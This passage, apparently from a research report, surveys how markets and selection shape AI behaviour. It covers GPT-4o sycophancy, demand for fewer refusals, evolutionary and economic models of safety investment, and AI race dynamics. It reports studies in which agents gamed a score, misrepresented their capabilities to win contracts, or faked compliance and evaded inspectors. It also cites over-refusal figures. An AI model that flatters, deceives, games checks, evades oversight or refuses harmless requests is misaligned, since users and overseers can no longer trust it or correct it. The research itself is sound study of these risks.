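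Before the release, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, feedback from the full release had convinced OpenAI there was a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Users' reactions had helped cause the problem, and they also helped expose it. People may give a thumbs-up to one flattering answer and still dislike a model that flatters them constantly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised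 to block future releases over behaviour problems even when trials with users looked good.

Some users became strongly attached to GPT-4o anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so these users weren't asking for that version back. OpenAI (2026) says some told it they needed more time to move creative work to other models. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026.

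By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT‑4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

Fortune reports that these users partly blamed the guardrails in the newer GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage such relationships. For this group, a safeguard made the product worse. OpenAI kept the guardrails but let users choose the newer models' style and tone, which may satisfy people who wanted warmth more than it would those who wanted a companion.

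### Roleplay and the demand for fewer refusals

OpenRouter records suggest that some users move to open-weight models to avoid restrictions. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay made up about 52 percent of open-weight tokens in 2025. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by the end of the year, so roleplay on these models would be roughly one in six tokens on OpenRouter. Closed models' share of roleplay fell from about 70 percent in May to 42 percent late in the year.

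Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models appeal to these users because content filters often restrict them less. Users can also remove a model's refusals or adapt it to play a particular character. OpenRouter doesn't record what people run on their own computers, so its figures could miss much of the demand for altered models. Download counts would be only a rough guide to that demand, since one download can lead to thousands of conversations or none.

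The roleplay figure doesn't measure demand for harmful content either. The researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they relied on software that labelled about 0.25 percent of requests, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The category covers adult material, but also roleplaying games and some kinds of creative dialogue. Many of these users may be hobbyists who care more about price than about filters.

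Even users who want fewer refusals may only want to avoid needless ones. One safety-trained model described earlier refused 48 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A novelist whose chatbot won't write a murder scene has a good reason to switch, but a token count doesn't show whether someone switched for that reason or to get help with a real attack.

It matters which kind of user is more common, because a developer could win back the novelist by making its safeguards more precise, without making outsiders less safe, but could win back the attacker only by weakening those safeguards. OpenAI seems to think that at least some of the lost users are like the novelist. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also planned to reduce false refusals and introduce an adult version of ChatGPT with looser content filters, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February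 2026* (ypyl, 2026). If roleplay users returned to closed models after such changes, while those models still refused dangerous requests, that would be good evidence that needless refusals had driven those users away.

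## Theory and simulation of which AI traits spread

Buyers can spread a trait they never checked for. In one simulated market, agents competing to use fewer tokens also became far less accurate. Mathematical models suggest that safe behaviour can survive competition, but only if someone can recognise and reward it. All of these results depend on rules that researchers invented for their models.

### What selection needs

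The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that these conditions don't require genes or even living things.

AI models easily meet two of the conditions. They vary in how often they refuse requests, flatter users or follow an attacker's instructions. Some also spread much more than others, as OpenRouter's weekly token counts show.

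Inheritance between models is harder to find, because even a popular model's dispositions carry over only if someone builds on its parameters, outputs or training recipe. Distillation also copies skills more reliably than refusals.

Prompts can be copied more faithfully than models. A system prompt is the standing instruction a company gives a model before any user writes to it, and another company can copy a successful one word for word. Users' habits can also spread when people adopt the assistant and instructions that worked for a colleague. The worry about cheap models is mostly about the models themselves, but much of the simulation evidence is about prompts and users' habits, which are easier to copy.

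### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development would meet all three conditions and that selfish AI would result. A system is selfish in this sense if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

The argument is that companies and armies adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals. An agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that merely avoids getting caught, so it will sometimes lose where the other would win. As users replace losing agents with copies of winning ones, agents that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off become more common. One careful developer can't stop this, because others will supply the less scrupulous agents.

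Boudry and Friederich object that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first is any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, which are broad enough to cover dog breeding. The second is blind selection in the wild, where no one chooses which animals reproduce, and the prediction of selfishness comes from this sense. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. AI development has so far been similar to breeding, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations.

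Boudry and Friederich admit that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous. They deny only that an ordinary competitive market meets those conditions.

Their main historical example is aviation, which became safer under fierce competition because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators demanded them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The example is good evidence that competition doesn't always erode safety, but it is less reassuring about harm to outsiders. Airline passengers are themselves at risk in a crash, whereas a company that helps make a model popular by using it for customer support isn't among the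 victims when a fraudster misuses that model.

Breeders also can't select directly for traits they don't observe, and for cheap models this limit matters more than any drive for dominance. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A buyer who chooses a model on price and resolved tickets acts as a breeder for those two traits. Selection on everything the buyer's trial didn't measure is about as blind as it is in the wild, so it needn't favour selfishness but has no tendency to favour safety.

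In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. AI could evolve much faster than animals do because, according to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, it could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design instead of relying on useful mutations to arise.

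The same researchers warn that partial control could backfire, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* (2026) reports the claim that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AI escape. Müller and colleagues therefore want people to keep absolute, centralised control over which systems reproduce.

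In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that the evolutionary methods now used in AI development belong in the breeder category, since people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Boudry condensed the argument into a letter to the journal in July, and Müller and colleagues answered that the threat was "too grave to be left to intuition". Both sides nevertheless fear Darwinian selection. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry's popular version of the case in Quillette, calls it "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures", and applies this to software as well as living things.

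Boudry's side seems right about today's market. DeepSeek's models spread because a company builds them and customers choose them. But nobody has centralised control over open-weight models. Each person who copies or alters one still acts as a breeder with a purpose, but there are a great many such people, and some want a model that never refuses a request.

### How an unmeasured trait changes

An identity that biologists call the Price equation shows when selection will move a trait that nobody chose. Give each agent a trait value *z* and let *w* be the number of copies it leaves. If the copies are exact, the average of the trait changes by

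Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average number of copies. In words, the average moves by the covariance between the trait and relative success.

Suppose four agents answer questions in a market that rewards only low token use. The agent that uses the fewest tokens leaves two copies, and the one that uses the most leaves none.

| Agent | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
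| A | 100 | 10% | 2 |
| B | 200 | 30% | 1 |
| C | 300 | 50% | 1 |
| D | 400 | 70% | 0 |

The average number of copies is 1, so A is one above average, D is one below, and B and C drop out of the sum. The covariance for tokens is (100 − 400)/4 = −75, which matches the fall in average use from 250 to 175. For accuracy it is (10 − 70)/4 = −15 points, so average accuracy falls from 40 to 25 percent. Accuracy did not affect which agents were copied, but it fell because the agents that used few tokens were also the inaccurate ones. This makes accuracy a correlated trait.

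If the four accuracies were instead 40, 70, 10 and 40 percent, the average and the market would be the same, but the covariance would be (40 − 40)/4 = 0 and accuracy wouldn't change.

Whether buying on price weakens refusals depends on which models are for sale. Price and safety were only loosely related within Anthropic's range, so choosing among those models on price would change refusals little. The link between price and safety is much stronger when the choice is between an American closed model and a cheap Chinese open-weight one.

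Copies are rarely exact. If each copy differs from its parent by δ, the full equation has a second term:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*δ) / *w̄*.

The second term is the average change that copying introduces. It can shift a trait's average even when every variant is equally successful, so an experiment on selection has to separate this change from the effect of selection.

### A market that paid for wrong answers

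*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, multiplying five-digit numbers and subtracting the results. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning off, and differed only in their system prompts.

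Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, and tokens were free. In the other, each token the agent wrote cost one unit, and errors were free.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor Claude had information about how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't have worked out how to earn more.

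Under the rules, the average agent in either starting population would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. With fines for errors, an agent needs to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, and at first the agents were right 37 percent of the time. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and at first the agents used about 309.

A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. Success therefore had no systematic link to any trait, so the first term of the Price equation was zero, apart from luck. Any steady change had to come from a bias in how Claude rewrites prompts.

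The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition. The last column is tokens divided by accuracy, which is the number of tokens the final population used per correct answer.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round | Tokens per correct answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 471 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1,600 |
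| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 572 |

Charging for tokens halved token use and cut accuracy by almost three quarters. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and the correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the two markets. The correlation therefore came from the model, which does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. Late in the token market, one evolved prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". Prompts in the other market had instructions to double-check calculations.

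Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. This tendency, rather than selection, could explain part of the improvement in the market with fines, though that market replaced fewer than one agent per round, so rewriting had less opportunity to affect the results. In the token market, any such tendency would have worked against selection for short answers, which was strong enough to overcome it.

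The token market also removed most of the variety among agents. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. That never happened in the neutral condition, where almost seven founding lines survived on average. A population this uniform offers fewer alternatives if buyers start to care about accuracy again.

This result is easy to misuse as evidence about cheap AI, because the token market rewarded wrong answers as much as right ones, and ordinary buyers don't. The token market's final agents used the most tokens per correct answer of any in the table, more than three times as many as the agents that evolved under fines. They also used more than the agents the token market began with, which needed about 835. Buyers who want cheap, adequate answers would have counted only the correct ones, and so would have selected for accuracy.

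The finding that carries over to real markets is the one about traits nobody pays for. Buyers usually pay for accuracy on tasks they can check, but they are less likely to pay for accuracy on tasks nobody checks or for safeguards that protect outsiders. Whether such traits decline depends on how they are linked to price, and some links probably exist. In the hijacking study, for example, Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better when it reasoned before acting. Buyers who prefer agents that reason less could therefore spread slightly weaker resistance to attack without knowing it.

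The experiment used one model, one kind of task and a pilot-tested prompt for rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues also didn't test a market that priced both tokens and errors, which would be closest to what companies do. Such a market might well have produced short answers only where they were good enough.

### When bad behaviour wins customers

In the token market, being wrong gave an agent no advantage but came along with being brief. Pilgrim and colleagues describe two other experiments as being about competition for approval or contracts, where bad behaviour may itself help an agent win.

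El and Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), fine-tuned models to compete for an audience's approval, and harmful behaviour increased as well. That fits the finding that people often reward flattery. Ying and colleagues, in *Evolving Deception* (2026), had agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent what they could do, which won them more contracts.

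El and Zou's models changed through training, and Ying and colleagues' agents changed by revising themselves. Both processes are closer to the selection that happens inside a developer, and neither experiment needed a population in which losers are eliminated and winners multiply.

The two markets also need different remedies. Fining errors would have fixed the token market immediately, because the buyer could have checked the arithmetic. In the bidding arena, a customer has to choose before seeing any work, so a bidder benefits from a false claim until someone compares it with the result. Reputation or a trial period might help, but a better price formula for the bids would not.

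Selection can also act on users. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each picked one of three inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be selfish or collectively minded. The models had already written strategies for each attitude, first in words and then as code.

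The assistants played three games in which individual and group interests conflict. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. In the collective risk game, players avoid a disaster only if enough of them contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows only if they limit how much they take.

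After playing four games, each user looked at another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that person's model and attitude if that person had earned more. The chance of copying was at most 73 percent, even when the other user had the best possible score and the first user had the worst. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations. The table shows where it settled, with welfare scaled from 0 (the worst possible group result) to 100 (the best).

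| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

Group size matters partly because contributors get back less in larger groups. In the public goods game, a user who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64, and so loses almost the whole contribution. Willis and colleagues also attribute the effect to small groups that consist entirely of collective users, who then do very well and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but a group of 64 almost never will.

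When everyone in a group had selfish instructions, Gemini's strategies still contributed enough to the public good to keep welfare fairly high, while GPT's produced nearly the worst possible outcome. Yet imitation spread the model that did best for its own user, even though this left the group worse off. In groups of 64, selfish GPT users took over 65 percent of the population in that game, and selfish Gemini users only 16 percent.

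The simulated users had no brand loyalty and no switching costs. Purchases on OpenRouter suggest that real customers have both. Most real customers also aren't playing public goods games. The simulation is most relevant to agents that share a resource, such as the small websites that aggressive AI crawlers have knocked offline. Hammond and colleagues recommend studying how well such simulations match real deployments, which would be more useful now than another simulation.

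### When aligned types survive

Evolutionary models replace the language models with equations, so their assumptions are easier to see. In general, a well-behaved type survives when it receives enough of the benefit it creates, and dies out when others can enjoy the same benefit without helping to create it.

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, start from Hendrycks's claim that constrained AI loses to AI that keeps its options open. They point out that a constraint can be an advantage if other people can see it. In their model, pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Some users are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who are happy to cooperate if they expect the same in return. The conditional cooperators can't tell which kind of user they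 are paired with.

In Ao and Wu's illustrative example, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get 3 units of satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Without moral AI, cooperation requires at least half of the population to be conditional cooperators.

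Moral AI lowers that threshold. If a conditional cooperator adopts it while everyone else is defecting, other conditional cooperators see the commitment and cooperate, which is worth 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 more than before. Selfish opponents exploit the user, who loses 1. If conditional cooperators are a share *x* of the population, adopting pays when

5*x* > 1 − *x*,

so when *x* is above one sixth.

Moral AI makes its users easy to exploit, which can eventually eliminate demand for it. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 percent of them adopt moral AI. Selfish users then earn 1.8 on average in material terms, while conditional cooperators earn only 1.16. If people with higher earnings become more common, conditional cooperators decline to a sixth of the population, at which point nobody wants moral AI any more.

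Letting people refuse to deal with one another can prevent this outcome. In one equilibrium, everyone uses moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't, so selfish users gain nothing. A marketplace that admitted only agents with verified constraints would come close to this. But other equilibria still favour the selfish, even when people can refuse. The bad outcome is a weaker guide to the next few years because it depends on a change in the mix of people in the population, which presumably takes longer than the few months a model stays competitive.

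Ao and Wu contrast their model with one by Ely and Szentes (2024), in which the AI itself reproduces, inside machines that build copies of themselves. AI that promotes its own copying can then spread at the expense of efficient production, especially if people can't clearly see what it is doing. Visibility helps in Ely and Szentes's model by exposing the self-promoting machines, and in Ao and Wu's by making moral AI valuable as a commitment.

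*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines users' decisions about whether to pay to check a developer's safety. A developer earns *b* per round from a customer, spends *c* on safety if it is careful, and pays a penalty *v* if it isn't. If customers never check, a careless developer earns more than a careful one whenever *v* is less than *c*. A customer who checks leaves after the first unsafe round, so over *r* rounds the careless developer averages only (*b* − *v*)/*r* per round.

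If *b* is 10, *c* is 2, *v* is 1 and *r* is 10, a careful developer earns 8 per round, while a careless one earns 9 from customers who trust it and 0.9 from those who check. Checking makes safety more profitable, but once all developers are safe, customers can save money by no longer checking, and carelessness becomes profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that AI becomes safe and widely used when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. Otherwise, the AI in the model ends up unsafe, and either everyone uses it or nobody does.

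Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether AI that depends on people will evolve to help them. They model lineages, which are families of AI instances that share parameters and a policy. An aligned instance uses a fraction *c* of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses all of its resources to replicate itself. In their model, dependence alone does not preserve alignment. If people support every lineage equally, the helpful ones have fewer resources left for replication, and alignment disappears.

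Support has to favour the aligned. Let *s* be the probability that people support an aligned instance, and 1 − *s* the probability that they support a self-directed one. If support brings an instance extra resources in normal times, equal to a fraction *B* of what it would otherwise have to grow with, alignment takes over completely when

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

If helping costs 20 percent and people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, a reward of 25 percent is enough. Of the conditions here, this one is the closest to a market in which buyers pay extra for safer models, and it fails if buyers can't tell which models are safer.

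Some alignment can survive even without such rewards, as a kind of insurance. Suppose that with probability *p* per generation a failure strikes all instances of a lineage together, and people tend to restore the ones that have helped them. A lineage with no aligned members might barely survive. If the lineage can also restore itself, with a capacity equal to a fraction *h* of what people can do, selection favours an aligned share of

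*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if that is negative, with a maximum of 1. With *p* at 10 percent, *c* at 20 percent and *s* at 90 percent, a lineage that can't restore itself ends up about 39 percent aligned. If it has 30 percent of people's capacity to restore it, the share is 5 percent, and at 35 percent it is zero. Poor judgement does the same damage. Even with no capacity for self-repair, alignment vanishes if people identify aligned instances less than about 74 percent of the time.

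People may also stop trying to tell aligned systems from self-directed ones. Doing so takes effort, and everyone benefits from the resulting alignment whether or not they helped to produce it, so selection can favour people who leave the work to others. Strict control can also fail. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, moderate penalties can make genuine compliance the best strategy for a lineage, while very heavy ones can make faking compliance or evading inspectors a better strategy.

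## Economic models of safety investment under competition

A company that pays for its AI's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and competition can push it to spend more on safety than is best for its industry. Competition for a large prize usually reduces spending on safety, even among developers who would themselves suffer in a disaster. Unlike evolutionary models, which track which types get copied, the models in this section assume that each company works out what is best for itself, given what its rivals will do. Their numbers are illustrative, so the models are most useful for showing which assumptions produce which results.

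### One provider and its competing clients

Tsoy models a single AI provider that serves several competing companies, such as the travel agencies mentioned earlier. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect for training its model.
2. Each client negotiates its own access fee with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
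4. The clients choose how much to sell, which determines the prices they get.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider's decision in step 1 already takes account of the fees it expects in step 2.

Safety matters to a client because accidents raise its cost of producing each unit:

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*ᵝ.

Here *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the avoidable accident cost at the baseline level of safety, *n* is the amount of safety data and β is how quickly more data reduces accident costs. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2 and β is 0.5, the unit cost is 0.4 with one unit of data, 0.3 with four and 0.25 with 16, so each further improvement takes more data than the last.

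Tsoy's model covers only accidents that cost the client money through fines or a damaged reputation. It leaves out catastrophes and uncompensated harm to outsiders. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful.

### Why rivals can overspend on safety

Take two clients whose products are fairly similar, with a substitutability γ of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If their unit costs, including the provider's fee, are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the first client sells

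*q*₁ = (2 − γ − 2*c*₁ + γ*c*₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ)).

In a market of size 1, its profit before paying for safety data is *q*₁². The table shows what happens if safety data cuts a client's unit cost from 0.4 to 0.3.

| Unit costs | First client's profit | Second client's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.4 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0.1152 |
| First 0.3, second 0.4 | 0.0860 | 0.0514 | 0.1374 |
| Both 0.3 | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.1568 |

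A client that acts alone gains 0.0284, while its rival loses 0.0062. So the rival's loss accounts for about a fifth of the client's gain, and the two companies together gain only 0.0222.

If the safety data costs each client 0.025, the first client buys it because its gain of 0.0284 is larger. The second then buys it too, since that raises its profit by 0.0270. Each ends up with a profit of 0.0534, which is less than the 0.0576 it earned before either invested.

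However, the price falls from 0.64 to 0.58, and customers gain 0.0312 while the two companies together lose 0.0084. In Tsoy's model, clients generally spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profits. They spend more than is best for companies and customers combined only if many clients sell similar products. When γ is 0.5, this requires at least eight clients.

Even in this setting, competition doesn't always raise safety spending. As more clients enter, each sells less and has less to gain from cutting its unit cost, so each adds less safety data of its own.

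### What the provider can recover

In Tsoy's main model, the provider pays for none of the accidents but still invests in safety, because a safer AI model saves its clients money and the provider can negotiate for a share of the saving. With a subscription, that share equals the provider's bargaining power. The share is smaller with a per-token fee, which raises the client's unit cost and makes the client less competitive.

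Suppose a provider with ten clients could spend $1 million on safety training that would save each client $150,000. The training is worth doing, since the clients would save $1.5 million in total. But if the provider can negotiate payment for only half of each saving, it collects $750,000 and loses $250,000. The clients would be better off paying it more, but each negotiates alone, and only after the provider has decided what to spend.

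On the other hand, the provider's safety work helps every client at once. With enough clients, the provider may do so much that the clients add nothing themselves. Tsoy finds that as long as clients still add some, the provider invests less in safety than would be best for the industry.

Clients who could switch to a cheap alternative, either another provider or an open-weight model, can negotiate lower fees. Their current provider's investment in safety doesn't change, because an extra dollar of safety work still earns it as much as before. If the provider keeps investing until it can no longer cover its costs and then leaves the market, this result is consistent with the earlier example of a small developer whose fixed safety budget took up more of its revenue as prices fell. Clients who do switch to the open-weight model get only its existing safety plus whatever they add, which is generally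 less than they had before.

### Rules that help and rules that backfire

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the clients never lowers safety. Clients who have to meet a standard will pay more for the provider's data because it saves them from buying their own. A standard that is too strict can still make AI unprofitable for the clients or drive the provider out of the market.

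Moving liability from one party to another may have no effect on safety. If a regulator shifts half of the existing accident costs from the clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety stays the same. New liability usually raises safety if safety work can prevent most accidents, but it can lower safety if most are unavoidable, because the added liability leaves everyone with less profit to protect.

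*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, who share the revenue. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Without a rule, the developer provides 6 units of safety and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 8. The developer doesn't provide less because the specialist would still add only 2, and the product would sell badly. Then a regulator requires the specialist to bring the total to 7. The developer can now provide 3 and leave the specialist to add 4, so total safety falls from 8 to 7.

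Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance, because each company can then rely on the other to do its part. Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A regulator who can't tell which model is more accurate would do better to regulate both levels than to set a weak rule for specialists alone.

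Uneven public scrutiny can have a similar effect to uneven rules. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company that has to keep its safety error below a limit τ to protect its reputation, and a newcomer that faces a looser limit. Let *L* measure how strongly the goals of safety and performance conflict. With unlimited training data, a company's performance error is

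(√*L* − √τ)²,

or zero if τ is at least *L*. If *L* is 1, an established company with a limit of 0.04 has a performance error of 0.64, while a newcomer with a limit of 0.25 could get down to 0.25. The newcomer can therefore match the established company with much less data.

This makes the market easier to enter, but it also helps less safe models compete. The advantage depends on how much safety reduces performance. If *L* is only 0.04, both companies can reach a performance error of zero. The better safety training methods of the past two years lower capability only a little on benchmarks, so they should shrink newcomers' advantage.

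### Whether prices can discipline AI agents

Companies can also lose money when an AI agent spends time on something other than its job. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether market prices discourage this.

In the basic model, each company gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent values the company's profit, but also a score that is worthless to the company, such as a passing test result obtained without solving the underlying problem. It divides the capacity between useful work and raising the score. The company knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

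Prices give the agents a reason to return to useful work. When agents throughout the economy divert computing capacity from useful work, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful computing is then scarcer and the labour used with it is cheaper, so each additional unit of useful work adds more to profit. An agent that values profit therefore diverts less capacity than it otherwise would.

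Shared risk weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that diversion can cause a loss that hits all companies, for instance when an agent's unauthorised actions damage systems elsewhere. If total diversion is *X*, the probability of such a loss is

*q* = 1 − exp(−ξ*X*),

where ξ is how sensitive the risk is to diversion. The loss destroys income but leaves the agent's score untouched. An agent that expects a loss therefore gets less from useful work and diverts more, which makes the loss more likely.

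The economy can then settle in more than one state. In Pinter's example, a loss destroys 99 percent of output and ξ is 5. The table shows the three possible outcomes, with expected income as a share of what people would have if agents diverted nothing.

| Capacity diverted | Probability of a common loss | Expected income |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in agents' expectations moves them away from it. The other two can persist, even with the same technology and the same goals. Useful work yields a high return if everyone expects little diversion, so agents divert little, but it yields almost nothing if everyone expects a disaster.

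The outcome depends heavily on how much AI is in use. If companies in this example had half as much capacity, Pinter's conditions imply that the only outcome would be no diversion. Cheaper AI would probably lead companies to install more capacity, which could make the bad outcome possible even if no agent's goals changed.

The effect of Pinter's remedies also depends on what other companies do. If all companies spend more on checking their agents, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Moving some spending from AI capacity to checking can work better.

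The risk of the bad outcome is hard to estimate. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers gave a single outcome with little diversion, but those answers are guesses. The mechanism also requires agents to value their owners' profits, since an agent that cared only about its score would ignore prices.

### Racing for a prize

In race models, the first developer to build very powerful AI gets a prize, and safety work slows a developer down. So far, no company has gained anything by being first.

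In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe teams that skimp on safety to finish first. In their model, danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

A simple model of a race shows how competition can reduce safety. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety level *s*, the highest score wins, and the winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. The leading team is 0.1 ahead in skill, and neither team gains anything if the other succeeds. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its rival can win with a level just below 0.2. The leader is sure to win only if it lowers its level to 0.1, because the rival then can't beat its score even with a level of zero. At that level, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

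Disaster is less likely when the teams are less hostile to each other. If each team values the other's success half as much as its own, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.2. The rival could win only by setting its own level below 0.1, and it has no reason to do so, because the leader's success is worth half as much to it but is more than twice as likely. A bigger lead also reduces the risk. With the original hostility and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

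*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives is higher.

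Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The reason is that a company can't escape a catastrophe by staying out. If *V* is the value of winning, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *D* the damage to each company, then the winner expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* and a loser expects −*pD*. The difference is

(1 − *p*)*V*,

and the damage *D* has dropped out. If someone will build the AI anyway and everyone's version is equally dangerous, a company does better by trying to win, however terrible the catastrophe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging the danger.

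In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. When there are few, they can also put extra resources into safety, so limiting computing power could increase risk. A government project that put safety first could reduce risk, partly by making private competitors more cautious.

Adding competitors can make a race less dangerous. Polborn (2025), a paper by one of the same economists, finds that the danger appears once there are two competitors and that additional ones reduce recklessness. This is probably because each competitor in a large field has only a small chance of winning, so it gives up less by refusing to take the risk. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to danger unless one also knows how they share resources and what each stands to win.

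### When rivals hold each other back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that self-interested rivals can sometimes slow down without government help. In its model, two companies continually choose how fast to improve their AI. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

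Profit grows at rate α with a company's own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
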